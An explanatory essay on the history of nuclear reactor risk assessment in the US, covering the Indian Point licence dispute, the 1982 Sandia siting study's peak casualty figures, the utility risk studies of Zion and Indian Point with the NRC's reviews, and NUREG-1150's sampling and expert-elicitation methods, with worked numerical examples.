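The dispute over Indian Point, a plant on the Hudson River north of New York City, was about code inputs. About 17 million people live within 50 miles of the plant, more than around any other operating US reactor site, according to the court filing *New York v. NRC No. 20 1037 joint resolution*. Its owner, Entergy, asked the NRC to renew the plant's licences for 20 years. As part of the application, Entergy had to compare the cost of possible safety improvements with the harm they would prevent.

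New York State argued that Entergy had underestimated the cost and time of cleaning up a large city. Such estimates can determine whether a safety upgrade is worth buying. Suppose an accident has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year and would contaminate the homes of a million people. If cleaning costs $10,000 per person, the accident costs $10 billion, and the expected loss over 20 years is $2 million, ignoring discounting. A $3 million upgrade that prevents the accident is then not worth buying. If cleaning costs $30,000 per person, the expected loss is $6 million and the upgrade is worth buying. A slower clean-up also raises the loss, because people and businesses stay away longer.

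In March 2013 the New York Attorney General submitted *State of New York's Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2013) to the NRC's licensing board, and Entergy submitted opposing findings (2013). The dispute eventually reached the commissioners, who sided with the state in May 2016 and required a new analysis, as the environmental group Riverkeeper reported in *NRC Orders New Analysis Indian Point* (2016). The Attorney General's press release, which Long Island Exchange published as *A.G. Schneiderman Applauds Major Decision by Federal NRC Commissioners*, emphasised that the disputed inputs could materially affect which safety measures were cost-effective.

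New York won by contesting a few numbers that Entergy had entered into the NRC's code, without writing a code of its own. But it had a state government's lawyers and experts, and the ruling came more than eight years after the case opened in 2007. In the *Indian Point Agreement* (January 2017) with the state and Riverkeeper, Entergy agreed to close the plant.

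## The 1982 siting study and the release of its casualty figures by Congress

The most often quoted casualty figures for US reactor accidents come from *Technical Guidance for Siting Criteria Development* (NUREG/CR-2239), a Sandia report usually known as the siting study. The NRC had inherited a siting rule from 1962, and in practice a utility could build nearer to a city if it fitted better safety equipment. In 1979 an NRC task force called for more remote sites. The Kemeny and Rogovin inquiries into Three Mile Island also dealt with siting, and in 1980 Congress called for a revised policy. The NRC asked Sandia to do the technical groundwork for it.

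Sandia's analysts estimated the consequences of hypothetical accidents and described the population around existing sites. They also worked out how much of the country would remain available for reactors after allowing for population, earthquakes, terrain, water and land use, and considered the economic effects of siting decisions.

### Five releases at 91 sites

To compare sites, the analysts placed the same imaginary 1,120-megawatt pressurised water reactor at each of 91 US sites, where the real reactors ranged from 50 to 1,285 megawatts. They then ran the CRAC2 consequence code using sampled weather and the population around each site.

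NRC staff prescribed the five releases, called siting source terms (SST). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Description of Risk and Risk Extremes in Sandia Siting Study* (1982), a set of notes for a briefing of the commissioners, defines them and gives representative frequencies for the three that involve a full core melt:

| Release | What happens | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| SST1 | Core melts, essentially all safety systems fail, and the containment suffers a severe direct breach | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
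| SST2 | Core melts and the containment fails to seal, but sprays, pools or coolers reduce the release | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| SST3 | Core melts through the floor, and the other systems that limit the release work | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SST4 | Limited to moderate core damage, with the containment systems working imperfectly, as at Three Mile Island | none given |
| SST5 | Limited core damage, with no failures beyond those in the design-basis accidents | none given |

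SST1 corresponds to the Reactor Safety Study's second category for pressurised water reactors, in which 70 percent of the iodine and half the caesium escape. To estimate how often an SST1 release would occur, the staff used round numbers for a typical plant. They assumed one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years, twice the Reactor Safety Study's estimate, and one SST1 release in every ten melts. At that rate, 100 reactors together would have an SST1 release about once in 1,000 years.

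Only SST1 caused many early deaths, so the analysts used it to test how far the results depended on population, weather and emergency response. They found that a release ten times smaller would reduce the average number of early deaths by a factor of 100 or more, because most people's doses would fall below a lethal level. They did not estimate the risk from any actual plant. Their tables omitted the peak values, which were the worst results the code produced for each site.

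### The disclosure of 1 November 1982

On 1 November 1982, the day before the congressional elections, a House subcommittee on oversight and investigations chaired by Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the peak values. The *Washington Post* ran the story the same day, and *Science News* covered it under the headline *Markey Elects to Release Reactor Risks* (1982). The figures came from raw CRAC2 output, which Sandia had given the NRC on microfiche the year before.

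*Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2000) reprints the subcommittee's figures for 18 plants. The highest figure for early deaths was 100,000, for Salem in New Jersey, which also had figures of 70,000 injuries and 40,000 cancer deaths. For Limerick, near Philadelphia, the figures were 74,000 early deaths, 610,000 injuries and 34,000 cancer deaths. For Indian Point 3, they were 50,000 early deaths, 167,000 injuries and 14,000 cancer deaths.

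The Reactor Safety Study's worst case had been 3,300 early deaths, so the new figures looked like a drastic revision. Part of the difference came from population, because the earlier study had grouped similar sites together. Sandia had shown in 1978 that the curves for individual sites spread widely around the combined curve.

### Peak, average and annual risk

The staff's briefing notes include a page of CRAC2 output for Allens Creek, a plant planned in Texas. It shows how far apart the peak and the average can be:

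- If an SST1 release happens, it causes 31 early deaths on average. In about eight cases out of nine, it causes none.
- The worst combination of weather and wind direction causes about 7,410 early deaths. Its probability, given the release, is 2.45 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 41,000.

Neither figure allows for the chance of the release itself, which is 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. Multiplying the average by that frequency gives the annual risk:

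31 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0003 early deaths per reactor-year

That is about one death in 3,000 reactor-years. The frequency of the peak is:

2.45 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per reactor-year

which is once in 4 billion reactor-years. The same calculation therefore yields 7,410 deaths, 31 deaths or 0.0003 deaths a year, depending on which result one quotes.

In *Transmittal of Information on Sandia National Labs' Siting Guidance Study*, Bernero (1982) gives a rounded probability of one in a billion per reactor-year for the worst case at a typical plant. He multiplied a core-melt probability of 10⁻⁴ by a 1 in 10 chance of a large release and a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst weather and population.

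The peak is so unlikely that it hardly affects the average. At Allens Creek, it contributes about 0.2 deaths (7,410 × 2.45 × 10⁻⁵) to the average of 31. The peak is also only the worst of the cases the code sampled, so a larger sample might contain a worse one.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also published average annual risks for two plants in the subcommittee's table. These risks cover the range of core-melt accidents at each plant, so they do not correspond exactly to SST1.

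| Plant | Peak early deaths in one accident | Average early deaths per reactor-year | Peak cancer deaths in one accident | Average cancer deaths per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Point 2 | 46,000 | 0.01 | 13,000 | 0.2 |
| Limerick | 74,000 | 0.005 | 34,000 | 0.08 |

The peak figures are misleading about the kind of harm as well as its size. Early deaths outnumber cancer deaths in the peak figures, but cancer deaths are 16 to 20 times as common in the average figures. Early deaths require high doses, which reach many people only in rare weather, while a release can cause some cancers in almost any weather.

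The peaks in a row do not necessarily describe the same accident. At Allens Creek, the peaks for early deaths and injuries have slightly different probabilities, so they must come from different combinations of weather and wind.

### The complaint from the NRC and Sandia

In *Comments on Washington Post/Wire Service Reports* (1982), a letter to the NRC's chairman, Sandia National Laboratories complained that the newspaper had taken numbers selectively from raw output and given the public "a very distorted and confusing picture". Sandia wrote that results cannot be separated from their authors' judgement about how to use them. It considered an event expected once in a billion years, about a fifth of the age of the Earth, to have no practical significance. An NRC official told the press that such an accident was less likely than "a jumbo jet crashing into a football stadium during the Superbowl".

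Sandia also objected that the calculations used a standard reactor and so did not describe any real plant. This objection is weaker for the subcommittee's table, which gives different peak figures for Indian Point 2 and 3 even though they share a site, and therefore the same weather and surrounding population. At least some of the calculations must have accounted for the actual reactors.

The assumptions about emergency response were a better reason to treat the casualty figures with caution. In December 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote to Representative Lindy Boggs, whose New Orleans constituents lived downriver from the Waterford plant. It explained that the peak figures came from cases in which rain washed radioactivity out of the plume onto a city more than ten miles away. The analysts had assumed that people beyond ten miles would carry on as normal for 24 hours after the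 plume arrived. Many would presumably have left or taken shelter if officials had warned them.

The NRC gave Boggs estimates of the risk to one person from an SST1-sized release at Waterford:

| Distance from the reactor | Annual risk of early death with no evacuation | Annual risk with effective evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mile | 1 in a million | 2 in 100 million |
| 10 miles | 4 in a billion | less than 1 in a trillion |

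The agency called these risks very small compared with an American's annual chance of accidental death, which was 5 in 10,000. The health objective that the NRC adopted four years later implied a limit of one-thousandth of that chance, or 5 in 10 million. For a person one mile away, the risk from this release alone would be twice that limit without evacuation and one twenty-fifth of it with evacuation.

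The clearest error in the press reports was the *Post*'s figure of about $300 billion for the cost of the worst accident at Indian Point 3. The figure came from another Sandia report, *Estimates of the Financial Consequences of Nuclear Power Reactor Accidents* (Strip 1982), where such figures covered the plant's whole remaining life and had to be multiplied by the accident's annual frequency. At a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, $300 billion gives an expected loss of $3 million over the plant's remaining 34 years. If Strip weighted those years equally, the figure implies a cost of about $9 billion for one accident. If he discounted later years, the implied cost is higher, but still far less than $300 billion.

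### The case for publishing the peaks

The NRC staff told the commissioners that the critics doubted anyone could predict such low probabilities and thought the NRC was misleading the public about the worst case.

The Lewis group's findings supported the first point, and the NRC had withdrawn its support for the Reactor Safety Study's overall risk estimate in 1979. Yet in 1982 the staff reassured the commissioners that Sandia's results were consistent with that estimate.

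The staff conceded that the probability of a peak was "quite uncertain" but said that nobody could reasonably dispute that it was very low. This is persuasive for a peak at one particular plant. The 1 in 10,000 chance of the necessary weather and wind direction comes from weather records and census data, which are much better evidence than anyone had for the frequency of large releases. Even if the estimate of that frequency were ten times too low, the peak would still occur only once in 100 million reactor-years. But with releases that frequent, 100 reactors would have an SST1 release about once a century, and the rarity of the weather does not make a release less likely.

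The staff replied to the charge of dishonesty that the NRC had published extreme results for years. They listed twenty environmental statements, several risk studies and a letter of December 1980 from the NRC's chairman, John Ahearne, to Senator Abraham Ribicoff. Ahearne gave a range of 700 to 50,000 early deaths and $8 billion to $100 billion of property damage for accidents with a probability of one in a billion per reactor-year. He offered the range as a possible basis for changing the liability limits in the compensation law.

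This answers the accusation of secrecy well, but it undercuts the claim that the peaks had no practical significance, because a legislature setting a limit on liability needs to know how large the losses could be. The peaks also revealed a gap in emergency planning, since they came from exposures more than ten miles out, where the analysts assumed that nobody was taking precautions.

The public was entitled to the peaks together with their probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick had recommended the year before that analysts present the whole risk curve, which would have shown both. On 15 November Bernero sent all the raw output to the NRC's public document room, with a warning that only analysts experienced with CRAC2 should use it. Three days later his division sent a notice to file with the output, warning that nobody should use it to evaluate actual plants.

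### Later use by campaigners

The figures remained in use because the NRC had no replacement for most sites. Lochbaum, a nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, complained in 2000 that the NRC had not updated its consequence estimates for individual plants since 1982, when the calculations used 1980 populations. He opens his summary by warning that a reactor accident could kill more people than the atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki. In the table, only the peak figures for Salem and Limerick exceed the Nagasaki death toll, and his column headings omit the word "peak".

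The NRC's goal concerns the risk to people living near each plant, but Lochbaum wrongly applied it to the whole country. He took it to mean that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the country's accidental deaths, or about 95 a year. By that test, an accident that killed 100,000 people would have to happen less than once in 1,045 years. The 1982 estimates put such an accident far below that limit. If each of 100 plants had a one in a billion chance of one every year, one would happen about once in 10 million years. Lochbaum's case therefore depends on his argument that the industry's probabilities were worthless. He cited the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, whose owner first calculated a core damage frequency of 1 in 3,030 per year and later revised it to 1 in 12,500.

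Other groups copied the whole list. NIRS's *Consequences of Reactor Accident (CRAC-2) Report*, a reprint by the anti-nuclear Nuclear Information and Resource Service, labels the casualty figures as peaks but also includes a column for property damage. CCNR added a second set of estimates three to four times higher because, it said, the Reactor Safety Study had found that different criteria for collecting data would raise every figure by that much. A single multiplier is unlikely to suit both early deaths, which depend on a dose threshold, and cancers, which in the standard model do not.

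The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave campaigners a stronger reason to use the figures. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Impacts of a Terrorist Attack at Indian Point Nuclear Power Plant* recalls the official's remark about the jumbo jet and says such a crash no longer seemed so remote. The 1982 frequencies did not cover sabotage. The NRC's argument assumed that several safety systems would have to fail together by chance, but attackers could try to disable them all and might wait for suitable weather.

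The Union of Concerned Scientists estimated that an attack on Indian Point could cause up to 44,000 early deaths or 518,000 cancer deaths within 50 miles, depending on the weather. Its estimate of early deaths is close to the 1982 peaks, but its estimate of cancer deaths is nearly 40 times the 1982 figure. Analysts had raised their estimates of the cancer risk per unit of dose since 1982, but by far too little to explain the difference. The NRC later commissioned SOARCA partly to replace the 1982 figures with more realistic ones.

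### The siting rule

The staff told the commissioners in November 1982 that the existing siting policy was "not seriously flawed" and that it made sense to wait for the new source terms expected the following year. Remote sites would matter less if releases proved much smaller. But the NRC did not publish a replacement for the 1962 source term until 1995.

In February 1995 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was still seeking comments on *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-4004*, the second proposed revision of its guidance on suitable sites. In December 1996 it issued a new siting rule that applied only to future plants, though no US utility had ordered a reactor since 1978. The rule states a general preference for areas of low population density but sets no numerical limit.

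## The utilities' own studies of Zion and Indian Point

The Zion plant stood about 40 miles north of Chicago, and Indian Point was a similar distance from New York. After Three Mile Island, opponents argued that reactors should not run so close to so many people. In September 1979 the Union of Concerned Scientists petitioned the NRC to decommission Indian Point Unit 1 and shut down Units 2 and 3 (Plaine 1983, *Indian Point Special Proceeding*). The NRC's director of reactor regulation granted part of the petition in February 1980 and ordered technical fixes, but let Units 2 and 3 keep running.

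In May 1980 the commissioners announced a hearing before a licensing board, which would advise them on the plants' future. They also set up a task force to consider whether Units 2 and 3 could run in the meantime. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the task force found no significant difference in risk between the two designs. It expected the fixes to help, but doubted that the improvement would be significant given the uncertainty in the estimates. In July the commissioners decided not to suspend the licences during the hearing.

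The owners still faced a possible shutdown or an order to install expensive equipment, such as a filtered vent or a core catcher. The vent would release steam from the containment through a filter before the pressure burst the building. The core catcher, a heat-resistant bed under the reactor vessel, would stop molten fuel from eating through the concrete floor. Whether these devices were worth their cost depended on how often the core would melt and the containment fail, so the owners commissioned their own risk studies.

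Commonwealth Edison published the Zion study in September 1981. Consolidated Edison, which owned Indian Point 2, and the New York Power Authority, which owned Indian Point 3, submitted the Indian Point study in March 1982. The consultants Pickard, Lowe and Garrick worked on both. Garrick co-wrote the definition of risk as a list of scenarios. Fauske & Associates and Westinghouse, which had supplied the reactors, also worked on the Indian Point study. More than 50 specialists spent about two years on that study, which ran to 6,000 pages.

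### Updating failure rates with plant records

The Reactor Safety Study had relied mainly on general failure rates. Pickard, Lowe and Garrick adjusted such rates to each plant's own records with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability using new evidence. The analyst starts with a prior distribution for a rate, based on other plants' experience and expert opinion. The analyst then uses the theorem to give more weight to the rates that make the plant's own record likely, which produces the posterior distribution.

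Take large pipe breaks at Zion. Berry, Brisbin and colleagues, in *Review and Evaluation of the Zion Probabilistic Safety Study*, Sandia's review for the NRC, report that the analysts' distribution had a mean of 9.4 × 10⁻⁴ breaks per year and a variance of 5.7 × 10⁻⁶. A gamma distribution with the same mean and variance makes further updates easy, because it treats the analyst's beliefs as if they were a record of *a* breaks in *b* years:

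a = mean² / variance = 0.155

b = mean / variance = 165 years

If the plant then has *k* breaks in *T* years, the new mean is:

(a + k) / (b + T)

Ten years without a break would lower the estimate only slightly, to 0.155 / 175 = 8.9 × 10⁻⁴. One break in ten years would raise it sevenfold, to 1.155 / 175 = 6.6 × 10⁻³.

For common events, the plant's record soon outweighs the analyst's prior estimate. Suppose the prior for reactor shutdowns carries the same weight as having observed four in one year, and the plant then has 37 in ten years. The new mean is (4 + 37) / (1 + 10) = 3.7 a year. Starting with eight shutdowns in one year would give 4.1, so doubling the prior estimate raises the result by only about a tenth. Berry and colleagues found that the choice of prior in the Zion study generally mattered little where the analysts used Zion data, but a great deal where they had none.

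The analysts also thought the Reactor Safety Study's uncertainty ranges were too narrow, so they generally treated its 90 percent ranges as covering only 60 percent of the possibilities. This raises the mean as well as the uncertainty. For a lognormal distribution whose range extends a factor of ten above and below the median, the mean rises from 2.7 to 42 times the median.

They did not apply this rule to pipe ruptures, reactor vessel ruptures or the valves that protect low-pressure piping from the reactor's full pressure. Berry and colleagues noted that the rule would have given substantially higher estimates for all three, and that the results were highly sensitive to this choice. There may have been good reasons for the exceptions, but they all lowered the estimated risk.

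### Risk curves and the containment

The Indian Point study shows both the frequency of accidents and the analysts' uncertainty about it with a family of risk curves, at confidence levels of 10, 50 and 90 percent. The owners called the 50 percent curve the best estimate and the 90 percent curve the upper bound. Power Authority of the State of New York and Con Edison's *Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1982) gives these frequencies per reactor-year:

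| Harm from one accident | Unit 2, best estimate | Unit 2, upper bound | Unit 3, best estimate | Unit 3, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any early deaths | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 83 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 29 million | 1 in 6.3 billion | 1 in 290 million |
| Any cancer deaths | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
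| 1,000 or more cancer deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 12,000 |

The low figures for early deaths depend on the containment. The analysts traced core melts through 12 event trees with more than 12,000 end points, which they grouped into 13 kinds of release. They concluded that only about one melt in 1,000 would cause a release large enough to kill people soon afterwards, because such a release would require the containment to fail early or the radioactivity to bypass it.

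The owners' public summary claims that the containment would hold in most core melts without a significant release. The Unit 2 cancer figures fit poorly with that claim. The median annual estimates were 1 in 2,500 for a core melt and 1 in 10,000 for an accident causing 1,000 or more cancer deaths. The ratio of the two medians is only a rough guide, but it suggests that about one melt in four would cause at least 1,000 cancer deaths.

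### Earthquakes, fires and wind

The Reactor Safety Study's team had judged that earthquakes, fires and storms added little to the risk. The new studies calculated these risks in much more detail. For earthquakes, the analysts combined a hazard curve, which gives the yearly frequency of each level of shaking, with fragility curves, which give the chance that a component or building fails at that level. A fragility curve usually has the form:

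F(a) = Φ( ln(a/A) / β )

Here *a* is the peak ground acceleration, *A* is the acceleration at which half of such components would fail, β measures the spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that *A* is 0.7 g for a set of pumps (g is the acceleration due to gravity) and β is 0.4. With an invented hazard curve, reduced to three levels of shaking, the calculation is:

| Shaking | Earthquakes per year | Chance the pumps fail | Pump failures per year |
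|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 g | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| About 0.5 g | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 20% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| About 0.8 g | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 63% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

If the analyst decides that shaking at the site cannot exceed 0.6 g, the 0.8 g row disappears and the total falls by a quarter. The Zion analysts set such a limit, and Berry and colleagues listed it among their concerns. They also questioned where the analysts had drawn the boundaries of the earthquake zones.

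An earthquake shakes the whole plant at once, so the analyst must combine the failures at each level of shaking before adding the results across levels. In Zion's leading earthquake accident, the shaking cuts off outside power and disables the pumps that supply cooling water to the diesel generators. The generators then fail, leaving no alternating current for the emergency pumps or containment cooling.

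The results differed greatly between the plants. For Zion, the study's figures add up to about one melt in 19,000 reactor-years, close to the Reactor Safety Study's estimate, and small pipe breaks were the leading cause. For Indian Point, GAO's *Response to Specific Questions on the Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1983), by the auditors who work for Congress, gives these results:

| | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
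|---|---|---|
| Mean core-melt frequency | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 5,300 |
| Share from fire | 43% | 33% |
| Share from earthquakes | 30% | small |
| Share from wind | 9% | small |
| Share from loss-of-coolant accidents | 10% | 61% |

Indian Point Unit 2 had soil piled against one side of its containment, which made the building more vulnerable in an earthquake than that of neighboring Unit 3. Its control room was also more likely to fail. The NRC's task force had found no significant difference between the two designs, but it was unlikely to discover these differences without studying each unit in detail.

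The owners also found faults they could fix cheaply. They agreed to test valves whose failure could let coolant escape outside the containment, and to check regularly that the cooling-water pumps were connected to the right equipment. At Unit 2 they rearranged the power supplies so that each diesel generator would run its own main fuel pump.

### Sandia's reviews

The NRC hired Sandia to review both studies. In each case the reviewers concentrated on the accident sequences and external events, while Brookhaven examined the containment and consequences. They looked mainly for serious omissions and doubtful judgements. Berry and colleagues still called the Zion study comprehensive and competent, and accepted many of its estimates:

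| Accident at Zion | Owners' study, per reactor-year | Sandia's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Small pipe break, then failure to recirculate the spilled water | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | Same |
| Large pipe break, then the same failure | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | Same |
| Earthquake that cuts all alternating current | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | Same |
| All early melts with containment cooling | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All early melts without containment cooling | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
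| All late melts with containment cooling | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

The 22-fold increase for early melts with containment cooling came mainly from the study's mistaken assumption that the emergency pumps could run without the component cooling water system, which cools equipment around the plant. Commonwealth Edison later told the NRC that the pumps would fail "in a short period of time" without it.

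Losing that one system could therefore melt the core. The charging pumps, which cool the seals on the main coolant pumps, would fail within about ten minutes. About half an hour later, the seals would fail and leak up to 1,200 gallons a minute. The safety injection pumps would start replacing the lost water but would overheat in about five minutes. Sandia put the frequency of this accident at about 2 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, more than half of its revised total for Zion.

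That total was about one melt in 2,700 reactor-years, seven times the owners' figure. The risk to the public rose by less, because the containment cooling still worked in nearly all the added melts. Brookhaven National Laboratory's later analysis for NUREG-1150 put Zion's public risk from internal failures at about the level in the Reactor Safety Study.

Sandia's figures also depended on uncertain assumptions. If the seals held, the total would fall by about a factor of ten. The reviewers found that Zion's procedures did not include tests of the pump rooms' cooling, and calculated that without such tests the total could conceivably be 50 times higher, though only on pessimistic assumptions about the operators. Plant staff promised to add a test. The fire analysis covered only two rooms in detail, and Sandia recommended redoing it.

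At Indian Point, the reviewers estimated that hurricanes would melt Unit 2's core 20 times as often as the study had calculated. They also learned that the owners had postponed a modification that the study treated as in place. The modification was meant to help when the control rods fail to stop the chain reaction. GAO reports that without it, core melts from such failures would be 17 times as frequent at Unit 2 and 23 times as frequent at Unit 3.

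The study had also omitted a pipe break in the component cooling water system, which Sandia considered the leading cause of core melts at Unit 3. The analysts had included Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category for unlisted accidents but gave it a probability much too low to cover the pipe break.

After these and other changes, the NRC estimated one melt in 1,000 reactor-years at Unit 2 and one in 1,500 at Unit 3. The Unit 3 estimate was above the study's 90 percent upper bound of one in 1,800, but the NRC called the differences insignificant because it thought the study's uncertainty ranges should have been wider. That is reasonable for the totals, but it does not excuse the omissions. GAO concluded that the study had identified the dominant contributors to risk even though it could not establish the precise level of risk. If Sandia was right about Unit 3, that conclusion was too generous.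 At Zion, nine of Sandia's 14 leading accidents were missing from the owners' list.

The owners had the clear advantage of knowing their plants. They could consult maintenance records, operators and designers, and they could act on what they learned. Their financial interest was a reason for caution, and the largest corrections all raised the estimates. But reviewers who look for omissions tend to find errors that made the estimates too low, and Sandia also removed some pessimistic assumptions. The owners' figure for Unit 2 was about ten times the Reactor Safety Study's, which was not an obviously convenient result for them. The postponed modification is the clearest warning about such studies, because the owners received credit for safety equipment they had not installed.

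The outside review was also limited. The draft of Sandia National Laboratories' *Review and Evaluation of the Indian Point Probabilistic Safety Study* (1982) took about 20 person-months. Sandia generally assumed that the owners had described the piping and instruments correctly. Reviewers could not fully examine the consequence code because it belonged to Pickard, Lowe and Garrick. Critics suspected that the code ignored how an earthquake or hurricane would affect evacuation, and NRC staff agreed that it probably underestimated the harm for this reason.

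### The hearing and the 1985 decision

The Union of Concerned Scientists and other groups opposed the owners at the hearing but could not afford a full risk study of their own. They planned to challenge the reliability of such studies and point out specific flaws. They argued, for example, that leaving out sabotage made the estimates substantially more uncertain, because a plant near New York might be an attractive target. The NRC replied that nobody could estimate the likelihood of an attack.

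In October 1983 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing board concluded unanimously that the plants posed no undue risk to the public. The majority also wanted the commissioners to consider the possible consequences of unlikely accidents at crowded sites, and to require a lower risk where an accident could do more harm. James Gleason, the board's chairman, dissented. The disagreement was partly about how much weight to give the size of the worst accidents, a question of values that no risk study can settle.

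Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff advised the commissioners in September 1984 that the plants did not need to shut down or add equipment to limit the consequences of a meltdown. The commission approved its decision on 25 April 1985, and both units kept running. The commissioners told the staff to follow research on filtered vents and to study whether high winds could damage Unit 2's control and diesel generator buildings (Chilk 1985, *Staff Requirements*).

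## NUREG-1150 and the use of expert judgement to quantify uncertainty

In the mid-1980s the NRC commissioned a replacement for the Reactor Safety Study, whose overall risk estimate it had stopped endorsing in 1979. It published drafts in February 1987 and June 1989 and the final version, *Severe Accident Risks*, in December 1990. The report is usually known by its document number, NUREG-1150. One of its aims was to quantify the uncertainty in its risk estimates, because the Lewis group had found that the Reactor Safety Study greatly understated the uncertainty in its own.

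NUREG-1150 covered five plants. Surry and Peach Bottom had been the models for the Reactor Safety Study. The others were Zion; Sequoyah in Tennessee, which has a containment lined with ice to condense steam; and Grand Gulf in Mississippi, a newer boiling water reactor. The analysts described each plant as it stood in about March 1988 and considered only accidents that begin at full power. For Zion they updated the owner's 1981 study, including the corrections from the NRC's review. They covered fires, earthquakes and other external events only at Surry and Peach Bottom, and did so only because critics of the first draft had complained. The NRC said it lacked the time and money to do the same at the other three.

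### From a blackout to an estimate of risk

The NRC uses a station blackout at Surry as a worked example. In a station blackout, a plant loses all alternating-current power, both from the grid and from its own generators. The analysts first used event trees and fault trees to estimate how often such accidents would damage the core. They then grouped accidents that would leave the plant in a similar condition, such as having the reactor at high pressure and the containment sprays not working.

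A second set of event trees traced each group from the first core damage to whether the containment failed. The branches included how much hydrogen the hot metal produces, whether a pipe bursts before the reactor vessel does, and how much the containment pressure jumps when the vessel fails. These trees were much larger than those in earlier studies, and the analysts sorted their many outcomes mainly by when the containment failed.

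The detailed source-term codes were too slow and expensive to run for every outcome, so the analysts wrote simpler programs that multiplied together the release fractions for each stage. They took these fractions from the detailed codes, experiments and experts. For each plant, they sorted the results into 30 to 60 groups of similar releases and ran the MACCS consequence code for each group under about 160 weather conditions. In the main calculation, they assumed that 99.5 percent of the people within ten miles evacuated.

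In simplified form, the risk is the sum over all the accident groups *i* and release groups *j*:

risk = Σ fᵢ × pᵢⱼ × cⱼ

Here fᵢ is the yearly frequency of accident group *i*, pᵢⱼ is the chance that it leads to release *j*, and cⱼ is the average number of deaths that release *j* would cause.

### Latin hypercube sampling

The analysts gave the most important uncertain inputs probability distributions instead of single best values. They then repeated the calculation many times with different input values, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, a version of Monte Carlo sampling that needs fewer runs.

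Suppose there are two uncertain inputs and the analyst can afford only five runs. She divides each distribution into five bands of equal probability, picks one value from each band, and pairs the values at random. With invented numbers, the result might be:

| Run | Core damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years | Chance of early containment failure | Early failures per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
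| 1 | 3 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.03 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.30 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 2.7 |

With five draws, Latin hypercube sampling always takes one value from the top fifth of a distribution, which ordinary random sampling would miss about a third of the time. This matters when most of the risk comes from a few high values.

The pairing is still random. If runs 3 and 4 had swapped their containment values, run 3 would have had 36 early failures per million reactor-years and the average would have been 8.1. The real calculation used many more runs, but the NRC warned that an estimated mean could vary by about a factor of two because of the sampling.

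The method can also link inputs that are likely to be wrong in the same direction. When a run used a high probability for one operator error, it also used high probabilities for similar errors. Without these links, errors in the estimates would partly cancel and the final range would be too narrow.

The published ranges leave out uncertainty in the consequence calculation, apart from the weather, because the analysts ran out of time to include it.

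### The 1987 draft

Sampling requires a distribution for every uncertain input, but there were few data on events inside a melting reactor. The analysts had used expert judgement in the first draft, and this became one of the main targets of criticism. The third volume of the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* records 55 letters, totalling about 800 pages, and reviews by three committees.

The critics said the procedure for consulting experts was not rigorous, some of the information was out of date, nobody could trace the calculations, and the results were badly presented. They wanted experts to work only within their own fields. The analysts had also represented uncertain quantities by a few separate values and had often given high weight to the most extreme ones.

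Some critics argued that the ranges were too wide because a dozen years of research should have reduced the uncertainty. The NRC replied that the Reactor Safety Study had rigorously combined only the uncertainties in component failure rates and had set the rest by coarse judgement. This is a good reply, since a wider range can be a more honest estimate, but it does not show that the draft's ranges were right. The NRC accepted that the discrete values could have biased them.

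For the second draft, the analysts replaced the discrete values with continuous distributions, added external events at two plants, improved their model of leaking pump seals, and designed a formal procedure for consulting experts. The American Nuclear Society's reviewers later described this draft as essentially a new study, and the NRC told readers to stop using the first draft.

### How the experts gave their judgements

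The formal procedure is called expert elicitation. The NRC describes these steps:

- **Choosing the questions.** The analysts picked inputs that were very uncertain, mattered to the risk and lacked widely accepted data. The experts could add or drop questions. In the end they considered 28, such as how much pressure each containment could withstand and how often certain valves would fail.
- **Choosing the experts.** Seven panels of three to ten people covered different subjects. The analysts looked for recognised specialists, judged for example by their publications, and mixed people from industry, universities, and the NRC and its contractors.
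- **Training.** Specialists in decision analysis taught the experts to express their knowledge as probabilities and warned them about overconfidence. The experts practised on almanac questions with known answers.
- **Presenting the evidence.** Researchers, plant staff and other interested parties briefed each panel, often for several days. The analysts also suggested ways to break a hard question into easier parts.
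- **Individual work.** The experts had one to four months to study the questions, search for more data and run calculations. They then met to explain their methods, but not their answers, so that nobody would feel pressure to conform.
- **Interviews.** Each expert then gave probabilities in private, usually to one analyst trained in elicitation and another who knew the subject. Later the expert checked the written record.
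- **Averaging.** The analysts combined the distributions with equal weights.

If *n* experts give the probabilities P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ for the same event, the combined probability is:

P = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / n

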